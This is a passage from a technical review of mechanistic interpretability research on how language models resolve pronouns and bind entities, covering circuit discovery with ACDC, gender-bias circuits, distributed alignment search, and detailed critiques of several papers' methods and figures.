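| Second "John" | Duplicate-token and induction heads | Detect that the name has occurred before |
| Last token | S-inhibition heads | Steer later heads away from "John", the subject |
| Last token | Name-mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |

The 26 heads are not a complete account. Wang and colleagues report that the circuit failed their most demanding tests of completeness, which check whether it includes every component the model uses. Some heads start copying names only after researchers disable the usual ones, a form of self-repair. Removing any single MLP after the first left the model performing well, but removing all of them made it fail.

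This circuit wouldn't resolve the pronoun in the sentences about Paul's phone call, because neither name occurs twice. But later work on pronouns followed the method used to find it, in which researchers first identify the heads that write the answer and then investigate what controls them.

### Gendered pronouns in GPT-2 small

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search. Their algorithm, ACDC, works backwards from the output and tries replacing the signal on each connection with the signal from the source run. If $G$ is the full model, $H$ the circuit so far and $H'$ the circuit without the connection, ACDC deletes the connection when

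$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H') - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the full model's. The researcher chooses the threshold $\tau$, and a higher $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections of this kind.

*Identifying a Preliminary Circuit for Predicting Gendered Pronouns in GPT-2 Small*, Mathwin and Corlouer's 2023 entry in a weekend research contest, applied ACDC to sentences such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", where the next word should be "he". MLPs mattered more than in the indirect-object task, plausibly because choosing "he" requires the information that Dave is usually a man's name, whereas "Mary" can be copied without any such information. One important route ran from the name to "is", and from there to the end of "isn't" through an attention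 key.

Their source text began with "That person" instead of a name, but one of the contest's judges would have preferred a name of the opposite gender. With "That person", the search also picks up components that detect a name or expect a pronoun. Replacing "Dave" with "Mary" would keep the behavior of those components the same in both runs and isolate the ones that handle gender.

Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, used three methods to find the heads in GPT-2 small that cause biased pronouns. They paired 5,083 sentences such as "The nurse said that" with versions about a man or a woman. The first method swapped the outputs of single heads at the last token, and the second was ACDC. The third, DiffMask+, learned which heads to swap together to change the pronoun as much as possible and the rest of the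 output as little as possible.

Five heads appeared on all three top-ten lists. Three random lists of ten heads out of 144 would share about 0.05 heads on average, so the agreement is well beyond chance. The heads were mostly in the final layers, while Vig and colleagues had found theirs in the middle of the same model. Chintam and colleagues attribute this to the different datasets. In their sentences, gender information has to travel from "nurse" to the last token, whereas Vig and colleagues edited the pronoun at the last token.

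*Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (Chandna, Bashir and Sen, 2025) found yet another set of layers in GPT-2 small. The study used edge attribution patching, which relies on gradients to estimate the effect of patching every connection instead of testing each one.

| Study | Example | What the researchers changed or scored | Main layers (0 to 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" | Attention weights at the pronoun | 4 and 5 |
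| Chintam and colleagues | "The nurse said that" | Mainly head outputs at the last token | Later half |
| Chandna and colleagues | "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded" | Connections between components | 2 to 6 |

All three results could be correct, because information about gender has to enter the residual stream, move between positions and reach the output. But none of them identifies a single layer where GPT-2 small handles gender.

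Vig and colleagues' sentences also did not show whether the components behind a stereotype help with ordinary gender agreement. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) compared stereotypes with gender agreement in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 7B. Only a stereotype favours "she" after "The nurse is nice, isn't", while the meaning of "sister" determines the pronoun after "The sister is nice, isn't". For each kind of sentence, they looked for the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of the model's behaviour.

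In Llama, the two circuits shared 66% of their combined components and 46% of their combined connections. Veloso and Schütze also tested each circuit on the other's sentences. The "nurse" circuit recovered 87% of the behaviour on the "sister" sentences, and the "sister" circuit recovered 88% on the "nurse" sentences. Disabling the neurons most relevant to stereotypes also made the models much worse at factual gender. The same components therefore seem to handle both stereotyped and factual gender. However, these sentences mention only one person, so the circuits may make a pronoun agree with a noun without selecting an antecedent.

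### Choosing between "her" and "them"

*A Circuit for Plural Reference*, by Anh Dang, Rick Nouwen and Massimo Poesio, studies sentences with more than one possible antecedent. After "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", a natural next word is "them", although "her" is also possible. The contrasting prompts replace "sister" with "bike", which makes "them" odd because people don't wave at bikes. The researchers generated 300 prompts of each kind, all of the same length. They dropped any "sister" prompt for which the model didn't predict a plural pronoun.

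The researchers had first checked that the models share some human preferences. People use plural pronouns more readily for two things of the same kind and for things joined by "and". In the regression, the probability of the plural pronoun minus that of the singular one was about 0.33 for phrases like "Mary and David", 0.13 for "Mary and her brother" and −0.53 for "Mary and her bike". Replacing "and" with "with" lowered the figure for two names to −0.34.

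For the patching experiments, the "sister" sentence was the base and the "bike" sentence the source. The researchers measured the percentage change in the probability of the plural pronoun:

$$M = 100 \times \frac{P_{\text{patched}}(\text{them}) - P_{\text{base}}(\text{them})}{P_{\text{base}}(\text{them})}$$

A fall from 0.60 to 0.45, for example, gives $M = -25$.

The main results are for Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers with 16 attention heads each. Path patching of whole attention layers showed that only layer 23 directly affected the output. Patching single heads showed that heads 12 and 13 in that layer had the strongest effects. In the "sister" sentences, both heads attend from the final "at" to Mary and the sister, and head 12 attends more to the sister. In the "bike" sentences, they attend to Mary.

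Dang and colleagues then patched the queries, keys and values of these heads separately. Replacing the key or value at "sister" sharply lowered the probability of "them", while replacing the query at "at" had no effect. To find what affects the value at "sister", they patched paths from earlier layers and found contributions from layers 15, 17, 19 and 21, the strongest from head 9 in layer 17. They also identified a head in layer 13 that attends from pronouns to their antecedents.

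| Head | What it attends to | Proposed job |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 13, head 6 | From "her" to "Mary" and from "he" to "John" | Keeps track of who each pronoun is |
| Layer 17, head 9 | From "at" to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister" | Forms the group |
| Layer 23, heads 12 and 13 | From "at" to the possible antecedents | Select the pronoun |

The layer 17 head attends differently when a group is less natural. In "Mary and her bike", its attention stops at "her", and in "Mary with her sister", the head puts almost no attention on "sister". When the researchers added "them" to the end of the prompt, the layer 13 head attended from "them" to the whole phrase. They found similar attention patterns with a second sentence template, in the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, and in GPT-2 medium.

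### What the patching supports

The role of layer 23 is the best-supported part of this circuit, because patching it changes the pronoun even when later components are held fixed. The description of the method is inconsistent about whether the researchers restored the components downstream or upstream of the patch. Only restoring the downstream components would block the indirect routes, because the patch doesn't change the upstream ones.

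The contrast between keys and queries is partly due to the experimental design. In the indirect-object task, the informative word comes after "Mary", so it can only affect the query. Here the word that changes is one of the words the heads attend to. Replacing the key and value for "sister" in layer 23 with those for "bike" unsurprisingly makes "them" less likely. The null result for the query is more informative because it suggests that the heads don't depend on a signal at the word "at" to direct their attention to a group.

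That makes the proposed role of the layer 17 head harder to accept. The head is named for its attention from the final "at", but in a decoder, a head's output at "at" cannot reach the value at "sister", which comes earlier. It could reach the query at "at", but patching that query had no effect. The head's effect on the value must come from what it writes at "sister" or before, and its attention from "at" may be irrelevant to that effect.

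The evidence for the layer 13 head has a similar mismatch. Dang and colleagues report that the head affects around 25% of the probability difference, but this isn't causal evidence that it resolves pronouns. The two runs differ in whether they contain "sister" or "bike", which comes after "her", so the activations at "her" are identical and swapping them can't change anything. Patching had a considerable effect only at the last token and at the changed word. The evidence that the head links "her" to "Mary" and "he" to "John" therefore comes only from attention patterns. Changing "Mary" to a man's name while leaving "her" in place could test these links, as could cutting the head's attention to the antecedent, which Mąka and colleagues did in translation models.

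Dang and colleagues also report correlations of 0.78 and 0.77 between the two layer 23 heads' attention and the choice of pronoun. The more a head attended to the second item compared with Mary, the more the model preferred the plural. But they pooled the "sister" and "bike" sentences, which differ by design in both attention and pronoun choice. As with Schulz's pooled English and French data, pooling could produce a high correlation even if the two measures were uncorrelated within each set.

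Patching a late MLP strongly affected the probability of "them", but the researchers don't know what the MLP contributes. They measured only that probability, so a drop could mean that the patch made either "her" or an unrelated word more likely.

The experiment also tests something narrower than choosing an antecedent. The contrast between a sister and a bike tests whether two things can form a group that someone might wave at, and a component could handle it by registering whether the second item is a person. The prompts that use "with" test grouping better, because they keep both people and change only how the sentence joins them. The score doesn't separate Mary from her sister in either case, since "her" could refer to either woman, so a circuit that chooses between "her" and "them" may play no part in deciding which woman "her" refers to.

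### Whether another search finds the same circuit

A circuit that depends on the wording of the prompt is weak evidence about coreference in general. Chandna and colleagues tested whether wording changes the circuits for two kinds of bias in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 large and Llama 2. For nationality bias, they compared "Afghan people are so" with "As expected, Afghan people are so". The most important connections hardly overlapped, although the added words barely change the meaning. The overlap was substantial for gender bias, where they compared "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded" with "The doctor did a miracle, and everyone praised".

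Further training also changed the nationality circuits, even when the text was Shakespeare and unrelated to nationalities. The gender results are more encouraging for research on pronouns, but they come from two templates with nearly the same structure.

Such instability may arise because a dataset mixes sentences the model handles differently. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that averaging over such examples can merge several mechanisms into one circuit. In a pronoun dataset, this could happen if gender determines the referent in some sentences and world knowledge determines it in others. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) instead finds a circuit for each input and keeps the components that appear in at least a chosen fraction of those circuits.

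Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, challenge the idea that there is a single circuit to find. They looked for sets of connections in GPT-2 that could do the indirect-object task with all other connections set to zero. After finding one set, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and both scored 100%, but they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of their union. The sets from twenty searches with the penalty averaged 99.6% accuracy but had only 11 connections in common.

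Chen and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible combinations. If the contributions of tens of thousands of connections are roughly additive, many different small sets of connections will produce nearly the same total. They conclude that a discovered circuit is one of many that can do the task, and that several of these are active when the model runs normally.

The results support the first conclusion better than the second. When the researchers removed the first set from the full model, accuracy fell to 46.2%, about chance. The remaining model still contained 1,193 of the second set's 1,289 connections. If the second set were a working alternative in the full model, it should have kept accuracy high. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or the connections outside both sets interfere.

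Their smallest set has three connections: from the input to the first MLP, from there to the value of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. It still picks the right name 86.7% of the time, even though head 10.7 is one of the two heads that Wang and colleagues found working against the right answer, because it lowers the logits of names it attends to.

The head probably attends equally to all the tokens so far, because its query and key have no input in this reduced model. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower John's logit more, and the model would predict "Mary". If so, the three connections solve the task by counting names, which is not how this head behaves in the full model. A circuit that works in isolation may therefore be a new algorithm that the search has built from the model's parts.

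Chen and colleagues ran ACDC several times, changing only the order in which it considered the heads. When they replaced the deleted signals with ones from a real source text instead of zeros, the circuits averaged 353 connections, 174 of which appeared in every circuit. How much the circuits differ also depends on what they have to do. With another search method, the least similar pair overlapped by 6.4% when the circuits only had to choose the right name, and by 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for all words.

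Heads may also be more stable than connections. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ranked the components of GPT-2 small without any source text, by finding what the gradients for different paraphrases had in common. Their top ten heads for the indirect-object task all belonged to the known circuit. So it is reasonable to trust a head that appears in the results across several methods and wordings, even if the connections between heads vary. No one has yet run a comparable set of searches for the plural-pronoun circuit.

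### Six parts or 150

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, study how a model predicts "her" in "The princess lost her crown". They split the model's weights into smaller parts than heads and MLPs, writing each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each piece responds to one direction in its input, $v_c$, and writes along one direction in its output, $u_c$. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. It gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost".

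The researchers looked for the parts of the model that this prediction depends on. The usual check is to remove all the other parts at once and see whether the model still makes the prediction. They added a harder check, adversarial masking, which searches for the combination of full and partial removals that damages the prediction most. If the parts outside the circuit are irrelevant, no combination should affect the prediction.

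| Pieces in the circuit | Probability of "her" with everything else removed | Probability under adversarial masking |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |
| 6 | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |

The six-piece circuit does very well on the usual check, giving "her" a higher probability than the full model does. It also works when "lady" replaces "princess". But it lacks the pieces that suppress competing predictions, and it fails completely under adversarial masking. Even the 150-piece circuit reaches only 0.443, compared with the full model's 0.586, so it is also incomplete. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the same problem affects much of the earlier work on circuits. No one has applied a test this strict to the plural-pronoun circuit.

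The six pieces form two routes. In one, the layer 2 MLP responds to the verb "lost" and raises the probability of words like "her" and "his". In the other, information that the princess is female passes through the layer 0 MLP and then through attention in layer 3, the last layer, to the position of "lost". Removing one piece of that attention output from the full model changes its top prediction to "his".

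The corresponding circuit for "The prince lost his crown" shares 95 of its 160 pieces with the princess circuit. A six-piece version of the prince circuit predicts "his" even when the text is about a princess. This suggests that the model predicts "his" by default and switches to "her" only when it has evidence for it.

The attention in layer 3 that carries the gender seems to be a general tendency to attend to the previous word. In this sentence that word is "princess", so the model can predict "her" without identifying the antecedent. A sentence beginning "The princess who saved the prince lost" would test this, because the word before "lost" is "prince".

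## Competing mechanisms in learned subspaces, 2023 to 2026

In "The princess lost her crown", a model can get the right gender by attending to "princess". A text about two people is harder because the model has to track which description goes with which person, a task researchers call binding.

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studies binding with short texts about two people. In one text, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to say which city Bob lives in. The task has no pronoun, but interpreting "he" poses a similar problem, since the model has to find the person who fits a description.

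### Binding identifiers

Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model marks "Alice" and "France" with one identifier and "Bob" and "Thailand" with another. To answer a question about Bob, it looks for the country with Bob's identifier. They suggest that the identifier is simply a vector added to the rest of the activation. For the name $e$ and the country $a$ in pair $k$,

$$h_{\text{name}} = f(e) + b_k, \qquad h_{\text{country}} = g(a) + c_k$$

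where $f(e)$ and $g(a)$ represent the words themselves, and $b_k$ and $c_k$ are the two parts of the identifier.

If this is right, exchanging the identifiers of Alice and Bob should make the model answer as if they had swapped countries. The researchers estimated the difference $b_1 - b_0$ by averaging over 500 samples, then added it at "Alice" and subtracted it at "Bob". In a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 1%. Exchanging the countries' identifiers instead had nearly the same effect. Exchanging both brought accuracy back to at least 97%, which would be hard to explain if the edits merely damaged the activations. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

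The identifiers also partly carried over between tasks. In a version with three people, where guessing gives 33%, accuracy was 88% with the model's own identifiers, 71% with identifiers from a task about coloured shapes, and only 47% with those from a task with biographies. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task for which the model used another mechanism.

These experiments changed a token's activations in every layer at once, so they are good evidence about which token positions hold the binding information, but not about which layers do.

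It is also unclear how far such a mechanism generalises across models. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch and found that binding identifiers emerged when the training data were varied enough. The architecture mattered much less, and even networks without attention showed signs of the mechanism.

### Three ways to find the right entity

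With only two people, a model could remember that the question is about the second pair and retrieve whatever belongs to that pair. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested whether this works with up to 20 pairs. A shorter example of their method has these two prompts:

- Base: "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"
- Source: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

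Normally the model answers "tea" to the base question. The researchers replaced the vector at the last token with the one from the source run. The new answer depends on what that vector contains:

| Mechanism | Information in the source vector | Answer in the base run |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The question is about the second pair | jam |
| Lexical | The question is about Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | The answer is the word "pie" in the text | pie |

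The reflexive mechanism is useful for questions like "Who loves pie?", where the answer, "Ann", comes before "pie" in the text. A decoder's vector at "Ann" can't include information about the later word "pie", so the model can carry a pointer to "Ann" forward to "pie" and follow it back to answer the question.

In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the last token carried this binding information in layers 16 to 18. With 20 pairs, the positional mechanism worked well for the first and last pairs but accounted for only about 20% of answers for the middle pairs, where the lexical and reflexive mechanisms mattered more. In a text with only Paul and George, the positional mechanism might account for most answers.

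The researchers also checked whether the vector held a pointer or the answer itself. They changed the source answer to "cod", a word absent from the base text. The model did not answer "cod" when they patched the last layer before retrieval, but it did when they patched the next layer. So patches at neighbouring layers can change the answer for different reasons. In a pronoun experiment, a patch might transfer the information needed to select George, or just the name "George".

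The relevant layers also differed between token positions. On a task about objects in boxes, positional and lexical information mattered at the object and box names in layers 12 to 19, while reflexive information mattered at the same tokens in layers 6 to 12.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then fitted a formula that combines the three mechanisms to predict the probabilities of all the possible answers. They scored it by Jensen-Shannon similarity, which is 1 when two distributions $p$ and $q$ are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common:

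$$\mathrm{JSS}(p,q) = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_a p_a \log_2\frac{p_a}{m_a} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_a q_a \log_2\frac{q_a}{m_a}, \qquad m = \frac{p+q}{2}$$

The mixture scored 0.95 on average. The assumption that the model always picks the answer at the indicated position scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every answer the same probability (0.50).

### Distributed alignment search

Patching the whole vector replaces everything in it, so if the vector holds both the technician's pronoun and the latest pronoun in the text, the patch replaces both. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which is meant to replace only one of them. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a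 transformed basis, meaning that it first changes the axes along which it measures the activation.

The researcher begins with a hypothesis that has a variable in it, such as "the model stores the technician's pronoun and repeats it". The procedure is then:

1. Run the model on a base text and a source text, and take the activation at the same layer and position from each.
2. Rotate both vectors with a matrix $R$.
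3. Replace the first $k$ numbers of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector.
4. Rotate the result back and let the model finish.
5. Adjust $R$ so that the output is more often the one the hypothesis predicts. The language model's own parameters stay fixed.

In one formula, the new activation is

$$h' = R^{\top}\big(M R\, h_{\text{source}} + (I - M) R\, h_{\text{base}}\big)$$

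where $M$ is a diagonal matrix with ones for the $k$ dimensions to swap and zeros elsewhere, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $R^{\top}$ undoes the rotation.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, and the output is "true" if the two hidden numbers sum to more than 1.8:

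$$h = (0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2,\;\; 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2)$$

Suppose the base input is (0, 1), the source input is (1, 1), and the hypothesis is that the network stores the two values in each input separately. Replacing the first value in the base with the first value from the source should then change the answer from "false" to "true".

The hidden vectors are (−0.34, 0.94) and (0.60, 1.28). Replacing the first vector's first number with the second's gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the answer stays "false". But if the researcher first rotates both vectors back by 20 degrees, they become (0, 1) and (1, 1). The same replacement then gives (1, 1), and undoing the rotation gives (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, so the answer becomes "true". The network did store the inputs separately, but along directions that don't line up with single neurons, so swapping single neurons would miss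 them.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the model gives the predicted answer:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{model's answer after swap } i = \text{predicted answer}\big]$$

A perfect IIA can still be misleading about what a subspace contains. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". In layer 9 they found a subspace with an IIA of 1.00 that seemed to encode whether one word implies the other. However, they could split it almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity. Similarly, a subspace that seems to encode "he is George" might contain "George" and "available" separately, with later layers connecting them.

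The researchers also ran DAS on untrained networks. It failed on small ones, but its IIA rose above chance when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. With enough dimensions to search, DAS can find ways to control a network that has learned nothing.

### The technician's pronoun

Trinley and colleagues used DAS to study competing explanations of pronoun choice. Their texts came from RUFF, a dataset of over 5 million items that Gautam and colleagues published in 2024, separately from WinoPron. A typical item begins "The technician thought that they had been having a bad day." The next sentence uses "she" for a customer who felt energetic. The item ends "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair."

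People almost always choose "they". Trinley and colleagues considered three things a model might do:

| Hypothesis | What the model does | Its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | Retrieves the pronoun that the text used for the technician | they |
| Recency | Repeats the latest pronoun | she |
| Stereotype | Uses the pronoun it associates with technicians | he |

The customer's sentence lowered accuracy from 83.2% to 51.2% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 93.6% to 80.4% in Gemma-2-9B. Recency is a plausible reason, since GPT-2 also relied most on later cues in the biographies. To measure each model's stereotype, the researchers asked it to fill the blank without any context. OLMo-2-1B chose "he" for nearly every occupation, including receptionist, so its "stereotype" is closer to a general preference for "he".

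The models saw the whole item, including the words after the blank, and then answered a multiple-choice question with the three pronouns as options. The researchers swapped activations at the token from which the model produces its answer. They therefore found the layers where information about the answer is available at the end of the prompt. The model could have linked "they" to the technician earlier, at another position.

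They used Boundless DAS, a variant of DAS that learns how many dimensions to swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced this variant. The table gives the best layer for each hypothesis, with its IIA in brackets.

| Model | Layers in model | Binding | Recency | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 8 (0.78) | 8 (0.78) | 8 (0.74) |
| OLMo-2-1B | 16 | 12 (0.78) | 6 (0.78) | 2 (0.60) |
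| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 14 (0.94) | 16 (0.64) | 14 (0.67) |
| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 10 (0.62) | 5 (0.72) | 10 (0.76) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 10 (1.00) | 10 (1.00) | 15 (0.90) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 14 (0.74) | 14 (0.76) | 7 (0.84) |

In every model, every hypothesis scores above 0.33, the score expected from guessing among three pronouns. Trinley and colleagues conclude that all three mechanisms are present.

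### How reliable are the layers?

The paper gives three conflicting sets of layers for OLMo-2-7B. The layers for binding, recency and stereotype are 14, 16 and 14 in the table above. They are 8, 0 and 6 in a later table, and 8, 6 and 0 in the text. The paper also has smaller inconsistencies for OLMo-2-1B, OLMo-2-13B and Gemma-2-9B.

The paper also says the researchers tested every second layer. But such a search can't include both layer 5 and layer 10, the two best layers reported for OLMo-2-13B. The same problem arises with layers 10 and 15 in Gemma and layers 7 and 14 in Qwen. The researchers may have searched these models in steps of five or seven layers, in which case the true best layers could be a few layers away.

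Some of the layers are also surprisingly early. In Gemma-2-9B, the best layer for binding and recency is about a quarter of the way through the network, whereas Gur-Arieh and colleagues found binding information at the last token about two thirds of the way through Gemma-2-2B. The tasks differ, so these results don't contradict each other. The layer 0 result is harder to believe. If layer 0 means the input embeddings, the final tokens have the same vector in both runs, so swapping them has no effect. If it means the output of the first layer, only one attention step could have brought information from the text to the final token.

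### Do the datasets separate the hypotheses?

A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is poor evidence for one hypothesis if another predicts the same answer. Trinley and colleagues therefore made three diagnostic datasets of 14,400 items each. In each dataset, two of the three hypotheses are supposed to agree on the source text's pronoun, which isolates the third.

The examples in the paper don't fit this design. Their source texts leave out the customer, so the only pronoun is the technician's, and binding and recency should always agree on it. In one example, the source is "The technician thought that he had been having a bad day", but the label for recency is "she", the customer's pronoun in the *base* text. If the researchers used such labels as targets, they would count a success for recency whenever the model kept repeating the customer's pronoun, even if the swap did nothing.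 Reporting the score without any swap would show whether this happened.

The researchers also trained a rotation for each hypothesis, froze it, and tested it on all three datasets. Averaged over the six models, the IIAs were:

| Rotation trained for | Dataset meant to isolate binding | Dataset meant to isolate recency | Dataset meant to isolate stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
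| Recency | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Stereotype | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

Recency clearly behaves differently from binding and stereotype. Those two have similar scores everywhere, and Trinley and colleagues say they behave like one overlapping subspace, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim to have found three separable subspaces. The binding rotation was not the best in any of the six models on the dataset meant to isolate binding.

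The rotations also do not always work on new data. In Gemma-2-9B, the frozen recency rotation scored 0.00 on the dataset meant to isolate stereotype, while a recency rotation trained directly on that dataset scored 1.00. If both rotations corresponded to the place where Gemma stores the latest pronoun, their scores should have been similar.

### What "91 to 99.5%" measures

Trinley and colleagues then combined the hypotheses to predict how strongly a model prefers each pronoun. Let $g$, $r$ and $s$ be the pronouns that binding, recency and stereotype predict. The score of pronoun $a$ is

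$$u(a) = w_G\,\mathbf{1}[a = g] + w_R(r)\,\mathbf{1}[a = r] + w_S(s)\,\mathbf{1}[a = s]$$

and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The paper's abstract says that this mixture accounts for 91 to 99.5% of model behaviour. The figure is a Jensen-Shannon similarity, not the percentage of answers that the mixture gets right.

With only three pronouns, a high similarity is easy to reach. Suppose a model gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A uniform prediction of one third each has a similarity of 0.92, about the same as the full mixture's score for Qwen2.5-7B. If the model is more confident, with probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%, the uniform prediction scores 0.73. Trinley and colleagues don't report this baseline, so it's hard to judge how much the mixture explains. The 0.95 that Gur-Arieh and colleagues obtained is more impressive because the uniform prediction scored only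 0.50.

Single hypotheses also do nearly as well as all three together:

| Model | All three | Binding only | Recency only | Stereotype only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.970 | 0.949 | 0.966 | 0.932 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.943 | 0.889 | 0.918 | 0.919 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.995 | 0.908 | 0.960 | 0.991 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.961 | 0.884 | 0.943 | 0.943 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.953 | 0.959 | 0.946 | 0.928 |
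| OLMo-2-32B | 0.991 | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.984 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.958 | 0.874 | 0.933 | 0.946 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.976 | 0.898 | 0.926 | 0.915 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.915 | 0.700 | 0.856 | 0.870 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.964 | 0.864 | 0.935 | 0.947 |

In OLMo-2-13B, the full mixture scores lower than binding alone and lower than recency and stereotype combined without binding (0.975). The full mixture could match either one by setting some weights to zero, so its lower score must come from how the researchers fitted or tested it.

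They conclude that recency and stereotype account for most of the signal and that binding adds little. The formula favours this conclusion because recency and stereotype each have three weights, one per pronoun, and so can fit a general preference for "he", which binding can't do with its single weight.

The probabilities came from patches of the whole vector, without the rotations, so the mixture isn't evidence for the learned subspaces either. For the models with 32 to 72 billion parameters, the researchers chose the last layer at which the base text's pronoun still dominated after the patch. The patch has little effect there, so the probabilities may mostly reflect the models' ordinary answers.

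### Removing attention heads

Feucht and colleagues reported in 2025 that some attention heads in language models copy individual tokens, while others copy whole words as concepts. Trinley and colleagues suspected that binding and stereotype use the concept heads, while recency uses the token heads. To find each kind, they patched head outputs at the last token between two texts that differ only in whether the technician or the customer comes first. They then zeroed the outputs of the highest-ranked heads cumulatively, one head at a time, and measured accuracy on 50 other examples.

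| Model | Concept heads removed | Accuracy | Token heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 1.00 → 0.96 | 21 | 0.48 → 0.76 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 11 | 0.94 → 0.16 | 72 | 0.80 → 0.44 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11 | 0.80 → 0.16 | 41 | 0.34 → 0.08 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 16 | 0.98 → 0.70 | 61 | 0.68 → 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23 | 0.98 → 0.86 | 49 | 0.80 → 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 0.88 → 0.30 | 1 | 0.46 → 0.90 |

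Removing random heads usually had little effect, so the large drops in the first accuracy column are good evidence that those heads matter for the answer. The smaller changes are less certain, because with 50 examples the fall from 0.68 to 0.64 is two answers, and an accuracy near 0.5 has a margin of error of about 14 points. For the token experiment, the paper reports a gain of 0.40 for Llama and a loss of 0.36 for OLMo-2-7B, but its accuracies imply 0.28 and 0.26.

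Trinley and colleagues conclude that concept copying depends on a few heads, that token copying is spread over many, and that the two compete. Removing the token-copying heads made Llama and Qwen more accurate, which is consistent with competition. But Qwen's gain came from removing a single head, which doesn't fit their claim that token copying is spread over many.

The ranking probably doesn't find the two kinds of head. A head that retrieves the technician's pronoun regardless of sentence order should have nearly the same output in both texts, so patching it should have almost no effect. In the token experiment, the latest pronoun is the technician's in the text that supplies the activation and the customer's in the text that receives it. Patching a head that copies the latest pronoun should therefore make the customer's pronoun less likely, but the researchers looked for heads that made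 it more likely. Either the paper swaps the two texts in its description, or these heads do something other than copy the latest pronoun.

### Changing the output by an unusual route

Even a subspace that reliably changes the answer may play no part in the model's normal computation. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

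$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

The information travels through $h_3$. The unit $h_1$ also contains $x$ but has no connection to the output, while $h_2$ has a connection but is always zero.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping $h_3$ changes the output to 5, as it should. Swapping along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ also changes the output to 5. The two runs differ by 4 in $h_1$, and this swap splits the difference equally between $h_1$ and $h_2$, so the base vector (1, 0, 1) becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap has used the information in $h_1$ to activate $h_2$, which the network never uses. DAS could choose this direction because it searches for any swap that produces the right output.

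Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small, on the indirect-object task with Mary and John. They used DAS to find two directions that carry the order of the names, one inside the layer 8 MLP and one in the residual stream after layer 8. They then removed the part of the MLP direction that later components can't read, and the part of the residual stream direction that three important later heads can't read. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

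| Patch | Inside the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only its readable part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

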